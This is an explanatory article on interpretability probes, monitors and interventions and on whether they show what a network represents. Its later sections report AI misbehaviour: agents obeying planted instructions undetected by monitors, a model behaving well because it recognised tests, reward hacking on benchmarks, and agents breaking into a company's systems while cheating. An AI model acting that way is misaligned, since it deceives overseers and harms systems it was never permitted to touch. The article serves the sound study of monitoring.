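# What working probes, monitors and interventions show about what a neural network represents

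## Probes, monitors and interventions

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its settings come from training on examples, so no programmer chose them one by one. Anyone who runs the network can record every number it computes, but working out how those numbers relate to the input is much harder. Researchers in the field of interpretability have three main tools for this. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, or of the network's behaviour, from the internal numbers. A monitor is a probe or similar reader that runs on a model in use and flags a kind of behaviour. An intervention changes the internal numbers to see how the output changes.

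Companies already rely on these tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, gives a reason to want more of them: newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written text may miss more. When such a tool works, its users often say that the network represents truth, a board position, or an intention to cheat, but whether the tool's success supports such claims is disputed.

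### Activations and directions

A network computes in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's numbers and computes new ones. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then produces one list of numbers per token. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position for a given input. In a large model, the list has thousands of entries.

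This example uses a toy network and invented numbers. The network's input is a short film review followed by the words "Overall, the film was", and it predicts the next word. Each activation has only two entries. At the final "was", the activation in a middle layer is (3, 1) for the review "A wonderful film" and (−2, 2) for "A dreadful film that goes on and on". We assume that the first entry rises with praise and the second with the length of the review.

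Each activation is then a point on a sheet of graph paper. A direction is a fixed line across the sheet, and every activation has a score along it. The score is the sum of each number in the activation multiplied by the matching number in the direction. Along the direction (1, 0), the favourable review scores 3 and the hostile one scores −2. Along (0, 1), they score 1 and 2. When activations have thousands of entries, there are a great many possible directions, and one activation has a score on all of them at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a single activation with high scores for tallness, symmetry, "pyramid" and "peak".

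### From a probe to a monitor

To build a linear probe for favourable reviews, a researcher collects some hundreds of reviews, labels each one, runs them all through the network and records the activations. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds one weight for each entry of the activation, plus a constant, so that favourable reviews get high scores and hostile ones low scores. The network itself stays as it was. Suppose that the weights come out as 1 and 0.5 and the constant as −0.5. The probe's score for "A wonderful film" is

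1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 3

and for the hostile review it is

1 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = −1.5.

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns these scores into probabilities of 95% and 18% that the review is favourable. The probe gives some weight to the second number because, in this imaginary training set, the favourable reviews happened to be longer.

A good fit to the training reviews is weak evidence that a probe works. When an activation has more entries than there are reviews, a linear probe can nearly always fit the labels, even if they were assigned at random. Researchers therefore score the probe on held-out data, which was not used in training. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls a probe successful when its average error on such a test set falls below a chosen limit. A tool counts as validated when it does well on data or interventions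 that its builders did not use to make it.

Real prompts have one activation per token, so a probe must combine many scores into one. The simplest probe in the Gemini work averages them, but averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Some of the newer designs by Kramár and colleagues use the highest token score instead.

A probe becomes a monitor when someone sets a threshold, the score at which the probe's output triggers some action. The toy probe flags "A wonderful film" as favourable with a threshold of 0 but not with a threshold of 3.2, even though the probe and the network are unchanged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of these two kinds of error on a validation set, a batch of prompts separate from the training and test data. They gave the most weight to false alarms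 on ordinary traffic.

The choice of threshold matters because a common measure of probe quality ignores it. That measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors on a language-model agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction. One of them reached an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to obey. (Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum in advance, so the test was slightly too small by its own standard.)

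If steps are independent, a monitor that gives a false alarm on 5% of single steps will give at least one on about 40% of ten-step tasks. Thresholds can also become outdated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that routine updates to a model shifted the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC barely changed.

### Ablation, steering and patching

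A probe reads a network's activations without changing them, so the later layers compute the same output with or without it. To find out what those layers do with an activation, researchers change it and let the computation continue.

Suppose the later layers of the toy network compute a margin between the two candidate words by doubling the first number of the activation. The network outputs "great" if the margin is positive and "terrible" if it is negative. The favourable review has a margin of 6 and the hostile one has a margin of −4.

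Ablation removes information by setting a number in the activation to zero or, less crudely, to its average over many inputs. If the first number is set to zero for both reviews, both margins become zero and the network can no longer distinguish the reviews. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. For example, subtracting 4 from the first number of the favourable review lowers the margin to −2. Patching, also called an interchange intervention, takes a value saved from a run on one input and copies it into a run on another. If the hostile review's first number replaces the favourable review's, the activation changes from (3, 1) to (−2, 1), the margin drops from 6 to −4, and the predicted word changes from "great" to "terrible", although the input text is still "A wonderful film".

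| What happens to "A wonderful film" | Activation | Probe score | Margin | Predicted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 1) | 3 | 6 | great |
| Ablation: first number set to zero | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | a tie |
| Steering: 4 subtracted from the first number | (−1, 1) | −1 | −2 | terrible |
| Patching the first number | (−2, 1) | −2 | −4 | terrible |
| Patching the second number | (3, 2) | 3.5 | 6 | great |
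| Patching the entire activation | (−2, 2) | −1.5 | −4 | terrible |

In the fifth row, patching the second number raises the probe's score but doesn't change the prediction. The probe uses the length of the review, which the later layers don't use in this task.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did a real version of this exercise on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They wrote template reviews with interchangeable adjectives and verbs, and looked for a direction that separates the positive reviews from the negative ones. Five different methods, including logistic regression, produced similar directions. Ablating the sentiment direction on real one-sentence film reviews removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. For a model that always picked the right one of two labels, that would mean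 a fall from 100% to 62%. Ablating the direction at the commas alone caused nearly half of the loss, so much of the relevant information was stored at tokens that have no sentiment of their own. The researchers could also steer the model with this direction. As they added larger negative multiples of it, the model's continuations of a glowing review became steadily more hostile but stayed coherent.

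Patching along a single direction gave more mixed results. The best direction, which the team had trained so that patches would change the output, reversed the prediction in every template review but in 53.5% of real reviews. A random direction did so in 0.6% of cases, so the effect is not due to chance. However, a local interpretation, meaning one that researchers have checked on a limited set of inputs, may hold much less well outside that set.

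The three interventions also differ in how far they push a network from its ordinary operation. Steering can produce activations that no real input would, and Tigges and colleagues say they are wary of it for that reason. A patch takes its values from a real run, but a partial patch can still combine values that never occur together, such as the toy activation (−2, 1), which neither review produces.

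### Vehicles, contents and the linear representation hypothesis

The word "representation" can refer to two things, which philosophers of mind call the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines whether the vehicle is correct or in error. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. In the toy network, the vehicle might be the first number of the activation, and its content might be that the review is favourable.

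Interpretability researchers often use "feature" both for the vehicle, meaning the part of a network that represents something, and for what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for AI researchers, collects passages from well-known papers in which features are sometimes parts of the network and sometimes properties of the world, such as a dog's snout. The essay recommends asking separately where in a network the vehicle is and what it represents, which might be dogs or only things that look fluffy. A probe with 99% accuracy on photographs of dogs may answer the first question without answering the second.

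The linear representation hypothesis, a popular answer to the question about vehicles, holds that networks encode properties of their inputs as directions. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. The step from "king" to "queen" roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman", as if gender had its own direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear probes or steering without testing it.

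The strong form of the hypothesis, that directions encode every property a network uses, is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that directions encode some properties, has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the claim didn't cover a failed case. Lee and colleagues would replace both forms with claims about one property in one layer of one model on one set of data.

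A probe's accuracy can depend on how researchers describe the property. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when they classified discs as black or white, but 99% when they classified them as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move.

The circle of weekdays also shows that a linear probe can succeed even when no single direction works for intervention. A linear probe for "Tuesday" can succeed because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six. But the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single direction moves every day forward by one. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) draws the same distinction for image models, where classes that a linear probe can separate need not have a consistent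 direction for changing them.

### Three claims

"The network represents sentiment" can therefore mean at least three things, and each asks for more than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the property can be recovered from the state. Held-out accuracy is direct evidence for this, and the toy probe would meet that standard. So would a probe for the length of the review, which can be read from the second number even though the model doesn't use it to choose between "great" and "terrible".

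A stronger claim is that the network uses the state as information about the property when it produces its output. Lee and colleagues call this a claim about a representation's use. They call the claim that the property is recoverable a claim about the representation's formation, and they complain that the literature mixes the two. The sentiment experiments suggest that the distinction matters in practice. In GPT-2 small, the direction from logistic regression sorted words into positive and negative slightly better than the direction trained for patching, with 89% accuracy against 86%. In Pythia-1.4b, patches along the logistic-regression direction reversed only 16.8% of predictions on real reviews, compared with 53.5% for the direction trained for patching. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but logistic regression evidently found a direction that worked well for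 reading the property and poorly for changing the output.

The strongest claim is that the state means the property, which implies that the state can be wrong. For example, the toy network might read a sarcastic review, "Wonderful, two hours I will never get back", and again produce the activation (3, 1) and the prediction "great". If the first number has the content "this review is favourable", it misrepresents the review. If its content is "this review contains words of praise", it is correct, and the mistake arises later, when the network goes from words of praise to a favourable verdict. The probe score and the effect of every patch in the table are the same under both descriptions.

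Five views on the matter differ in which of these claims they take validation to support:

- Those who hold that a probe shows recoverable information and no more accept only the weakest claim, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, warn that with a complex enough probe even this is largely a fact about the data.
- Those who trust a monitor without knowing what it reads, a position close to the task-centred approach of Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, take validation to show that the property can be recovered well enough for the job, and leave use and meaning open.
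- For Harding, validation can support all three claims, provided that removing the information makes the network's output worse and correcting a mistaken state makes it better.
- Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, tie content to a state's role in an algorithm, so that interventions support the claim of use and, where they match the network to a simpler algorithm (a relation called causal abstraction), help to support the claim of meaning too.
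- Those who think that content needs more than causal role, among them the philosopher Nicholas Shea, let validation support recovery and use, but make meaning depend also on what learning or selection has shaped the system to do.

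## The view that a probe shows recoverable information and no more

A probe's accuracy depends on the activations it reads, the kind of classifier it is, and the examples used to train and test it. On the most cautious of the five views, high accuracy therefore supports only the conclusion that a classifier of this kind can recover the property from these activations on similar inputs. It doesn't establish whether the network uses the property or has a state that means it.

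The main arguments for this view date from 2019 to 2021, when researchers probed language models mostly for grammar. The models were chiefly ELMo and BERT, which are tiny by today's standards, but the arguments don't depend on model size.

### Control tasks

Many early studies trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activation at that word, and took high accuracy as evidence that the network had learned some grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that the probe might have learned the task itself. Their own probes were trained on nearly 40,000 labelled sentences. If an activation reveals which word it belongs to, a probe with that much training can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the network has learned nothing about nouns.

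Hewitt and Liang built a control task to test how well a probe could do by memorising. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it the same in every sentence. No network could have learned these labels in advance, so a probe has to recognise the word and remember its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

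| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score nearly the same on the real grammatical labels, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units also learned meaningless labels almost as well, so the extra tenth of a point it scores over the linear probe is not evidence about what ELMo represents.

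Measuring selectivity also cast doubt on a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which seemed to show that the first layer represented parts of speech better. But the probe's selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses the word's identity to predict its part of speech. Even with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, the probe scored 96.3%.

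*Probing via Prompting* (2022) showed that the control task has its own weakness. The paper's probing method reached 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. A high control score depends partly on the activations, because the probe needs them to identify the word, but control tasks rest on the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for success with random labels.

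A probe with high selectivity may still be detecting another property that correlates with the labelled one, because the control task tests for only one shortcut, memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the labelled property.

### The data-processing argument

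Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the talk of "information" in activations literally and arrived at a more radical criticism. The standard measure of how much one thing tells you about another is mutual information. Let T be the property, such as a word's part of speech, and R the activation. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The mutual information is the difference:

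I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and the team's best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. BERT's activations therefore held at least about 3.4 bits of information about part of speech. This is a lower bound because an imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than a perfect one would. Anyone who wants to measure information should therefore use the most powerful probe available, since a better probe gives a better estimate. This approach also removes Hewitt and Liang's worry, because a probe can't learn to predict T from R unless R holds information about T.

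The trouble comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality: no computation on some data can increase the information that the data hold about something else. Let S be the sentence. BERT computes its activations from S alone, so they can't hold more information about T than S does. Now assume that two different sentences never give exactly the same activations, which is very plausible for long lists of real numbers. Then some function, BERT⁻¹, turns the activations back into the sentence. This function is also a computation on data, so the inequality applies a second time:

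I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms must be equal. BERT's activations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence does.

The proof doesn't depend on grammar or on what BERT has learned, so it would also apply to an untrained network, as long as different inputs produced different activations. If "this layer contains information about sentiment" is a claim about mutual information, it was already true before training. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

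Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT in eleven languages with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five languages, and in several others, including Basque and Turkish, its estimated advantage was negative. In theory the true advantage can't be negative, because BERT's activations determine the word and so hold at least as much information as fastText. The probes were harder to train on BERT's activations with the data available. The experiments therefore partly measured how easily a probe could extract the information, and the researchers urged the field to define this ease of extraction properly.

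### Usable information

A candidate definition already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. For each predictor f in the family, take the average of −log f[x](y), where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the correct answer y after seeing x. The smallest average that any member of the family can reach is H_V(Y | X). With H_V(Y) as the best score without seeing x, the usable information is

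I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. They describe this increase as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says instead that the computation creates no new information but makes existing information more usable.

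A small invented example shows the difference in a network. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the property is whether they are equal. The two numbers together determine the property, so the mutual information is one bit. But the best a logistic-regression probe can do on this measure is predict 50% every time, so the usable information for such probes is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they aren't, and the same kind of probe can recover the full bit.

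Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this theory in *Conditional probing* (2021) to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They argued that mutual information is the wrong thing for probes to estimate. If someone gave every sentence its own arbitrary number, those numbers would have the same mutual information with grammar as BERT's activations, even though the activations are more useful.

They also improved the comparison of layers. Their method trains one probe on the word embedding alone and another on the embedding together with a later activation, and the difference in performance measures what the later activation adds. In the model RoBERTa, only the part-of-speech information already available in the word embeddings faded in the later layers. The rest survived much deeper into the network, although part-of-speech information as a whole had seemed to fade. In ELMo, the first layer's lead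 over the second shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

Voita and Titov measured the effort of extraction differently, by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels with a probe's help, including the bits needed to describe the probe itself. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) quotes their figures for one layer, where accuracy was 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones took 470. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends always reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, because a researcher can game either one alone.

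None of this settles which family of probes is right. Neuroscientists face the same choice when they decode brain activity, and they often favour linear decoders. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) explains that later neurons could plausibly read linearly decodable information in a single step. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) objects to fixing such limits in advance, because the brain is a deep network and can handle codes of any complexity. Even if a network's later layers could read a piece of information, they may not do so.

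### Information that goes unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on ordinary sentences, where guessing would score 50%. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on an equally large mixed set.

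Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still nearly equal.

In a further test, networks learned to judge whether two artificial strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The insertion was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this kind of noise. These results show that a trained network can retain information its task doesn't require, though they don't directly test whether the network uses that information.

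In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from a network's activations to test whether the network uses it. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activations to remove the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the network on the altered activations and measured how well it predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

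With its activations intact, BERT named 94% of words correctly in this experiment, in which the words themselves were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
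| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing that information didn't hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation in general, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can recover accurately.

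The other rows need careful interpretation. Removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was nearly as destructive. The result for phrase boundaries depends on whether the words to be predicted are hidden, as they are in BERT's training. When they were hidden, removing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that an earlier stage of the network may already have used the information.

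### Probing since 2025

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on Llama and Qwen models to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the study trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

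*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots, separates two levels of recoverability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe works on new examples of the same kind as its training data. If the target object in every training example was a red mug, a probe for the target's position might just track the red mug. A property is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still tracks it when researchers deliberately change the input. The study treats steerability as a further question. A property is steerable if changing the model's representation along the probe's direction changes the robot's actions accordingly.

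*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares what a probe reads with what drives a language model's output. It uses a sparse autoencoder to express each of the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. It then ranks the features by their weight in the probe and by their influence on whether the model answers "True" or "False". The two rankings overlap only weakly. Ablating features that rank high on both flips the model's answer far more often than ablating features that matter only to the probe. Ablating the probe-only features changes the probe's score but leaves the answer alone. Review length in the toy network was also a feature that mattered only to the probe.

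An encoding probe reverses the usual method by predicting a model's activations from properties of the input. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difficulty of comparing ordinary probe results across properties. In the speech model wav2vec2, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. This doesn't mean that the speaker matters more to the model, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

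An encoding probe predicts the activations from known properties, here the acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and words. Its error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it fails to predict. The researchers then leave out one group of properties, refit the probe and measure how much the error grows. The growth shows what that group contributes beyond all the others, so a property that is recoverable only because it correlates with another contributes little.

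By this measure, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity in the basic wav2vec2 model, although the speaker was easier to decode. The contrast was sharper in a version trained further to recognise speakers. In its top layers, leaving out the speaker made the activations almost entirely unpredictable, while leaving out the speech sounds hardly mattered. An ordinary probe could still recover the speech sounds from those layers with fair accuracy.

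Grammatical categories correlate strongly with particular words, so earlier probes for grammar in BERT might have detected only the words. Shen and colleagues also used the method to rule this out, finding that grammar improved the prediction of BERT's activations even when the words were already among the predictors.

The encoding probe's results also depend on the researcher's choices. A group of properties tends to look more important when it is described with more numbers. When Shen and colleagues cut the description of each word from 100 numbers to 25, the description's measured contribution fell to 57% of the original. The method is purely observational, so it can't show whether a property affects the output, however much or little of the variation in an activation that property accounts for.

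### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have had much the same dispute about brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) coined the term "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence of what the pattern represents. They argue that the dictum is false, mainly because researchers rarely know which information their decoder has used.

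Their chief example comes from the primary visual cortex, where small columns of cells respond to lines of particular orientations. A decoder can identify which orientation a person is looking at from a functional MRI scan. But each point in a typical scan is more than 2 millimetres across, and the columns in humans are only about 2 millimetres apart, so the scan is too coarse to show them clearly. The decoder may be using slight imbalances in how the scan samples the columns, a large-scale bias in how this area maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the picture. Although the brain does represent orientation there, the decoder may be recovering it from a signal that the brain never uses.

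Decoding can also point to the wrong brain region. Decoders recover the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from an area called MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

Scanner biases don't arise with artificial networks, because researchers can record every number in an activation exactly. But a probe on perfect recordings can still use the wrong information, as the red mug example shows. Decoding also doesn't reveal the form in which a system holds the information. The simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered binary representations of numbers from features of their decimal form, only because the two number systems correspond.

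*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) states that calling information in a brain region a representation means more than that the information can be recovered. It also means that the activity serves to convey that information to other parts of the brain, which decoding alone can't establish.

### The case from informational theories

Fred Dretske and other philosophers rejected a sharp distinction between information and representation. They argued that carrying information, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature, is the basis of representing. On Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. Later versions require only that the state makes it more probable.

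Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that if a probe can almost always detect whether a cat is present from a network's activations alone, those activations likely represent the cat, and at the very least carry information about it. If representing something means carrying information about it, a good probe is direct evidence of representation.

Defenders of the cautious view can reply that representing something takes more than carrying information about it. By the data-processing argument, the raw text carries all the information that the activations do. If carrying information were enough, the text would already represent everything a probe could find in the network, and so would an encrypted copy of the text. Requiring the information to be easy to extract would exclude the encrypted copy, but then what the network represents would depend on which probes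 we decide to count as simple.

Error is another difficulty. If a state carries the information that a review is favourable only when the review certainly is favourable, the state can never be wrong, so it could not misrepresent the sarcastic review in the toy example. Dretske allows for error by making what a state represents depend on the information it carried at the end of a learning period, so the state can later occur when that content is false. But his account then depends on the system's history, which a probe on a finished network doesn't examine. Versions that require only that a state raise the probability of what it represents also allow error, but they admit far too many contents, because a single activation raises the probability of many things.

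Goldstein and Levinstein defend the view that language models have representations, and their case uses five conditions taken from different theories, one of which is information. They also raise the main worry about probes. A probe on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game, might recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the position of the discs on its own. They accept that a successful probe leaves this serious question open, and they turn to interventions to rule the possibility out.

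Information is still usually necessary for representation, so failed probes have some value. If no reasonable probe can recover a property from a layer, the later layers are unlikely to be getting it from there, and Ravichander and colleagues note that a negative result can mean more than a positive one. In some cases, recoverability is itself what people need to know. Shen and colleagues mention privacy as an example. If a probe can be used to identify a speaker from a model's activations, anyone who obtains those activations could identify the speaker too, whether or not the model ever uses the speaker's identity.

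## The view that a monitor can be trusted without knowing what it reads

A company worried about privacy may need to know only whether a probe can identify a speaker. Many people who run monitors think that they, too, need to know only whether the monitor works. On this pragmatic view, users should judge a monitor by how often it catches the behaviour they care about and how often it raises a false alarm, which they can do without making any claim about what the activations mean.

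The dispute over the pragmatic view is largely about how much the users of a monitor need to know about what it responds to. People can fit a smoke alarm in a hallway without deciding whether it represents fire, but someone who knows that it responds to particles in the air also knows not to fit it next to a shower.

### What the laboratories say

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and picks a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the problem. A proxy task is good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about their progress on the problem itself. The team recommends first trying the methods that are simplest and take the least effort, including those that don't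 use the model's internals.

The team came to this view partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. People can often name the features these autoencoders learn, and the team expected probes built on such features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. If knowing what a classifier reads made it more dependable, these probes should have done better.

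Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, got a similar result with individual neurons, the units inside a layer. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output, without training a detector on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Choosing neurons by meaning is therefore useful when there are no labels, though training a classifier will usually work better when there are plenty.

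The DeepMind team opens with an example of steering rather than monitoring. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in scenarios built to tempt it into misconduct. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios but said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were as simple as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". When they steered the model away from these directions, it voiced suspicion less often, and with some of the directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

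The researchers could conclude without a theory of content that the perfect score was partly due to the model's recognising the tests. It is harder to explain why recognising them had this effect. The DeepMind team says the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The steering results fit both explanations, but a model that behaves well only to pass tests is more worrying than one that sometimes needs a reminder.

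Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction, though not as far. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly at a full account of how networks work. Over the past year it has shifted towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. But the team also investigates incidents, such as attacks by models on real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A monitor's catch rate doesn't show this, so the investigations need tools that describe what activations represent, such as the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

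A critical forum post, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that pursuing metrics drives out pursuing understanding, because interpretability methods require extra resources yet compete on the same metrics as methods that ignore a model's insides. Work then survives if it does well on the metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. This may well be true of the field as a whole, but it gives someone choosing a monitor this week no reason to pick the one with the worse score.

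### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers didn't intend, for example by stealing the answer key or manipulating the grader. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes meant to catch reward hacking as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and promotes its probes for monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

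The researchers ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. They found reward hacking in 50–96% of rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task. Their examples are recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem independently. These behaviours are much less serious than breaking into a company, and such a broad definition probably helps explain the high rates.

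The definition also affects how hard the probe's task is. If a rollout can count as a hack because the model reasoned about hidden tests, a probe that responds to the topic of hidden tests will often agree with the label, even when it hasn't detected any cheating.

The researchers found their signal using difference in means on simple synthetic examples of code. This method averages the activations for each of two groups of examples, here with and without hacking, and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose activations have two entries, and the averages are (4, 1) for hacks and (1, 2) for honest code. The direction is (3, −1), and a new activation of (3, 1) has a score of 8 along it. The direction includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, so it can pick up length by accident, as the toy probe for film reviews did.

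Goodfire reports that the probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught hacks that language models missed when reading the written reasoning. It suggests using the probes to pause a run during a hack, or to find broken and impossible tasks that encourage cheating. Goodfire considers having a second language model judge the outputs too slow and expensive at scale.

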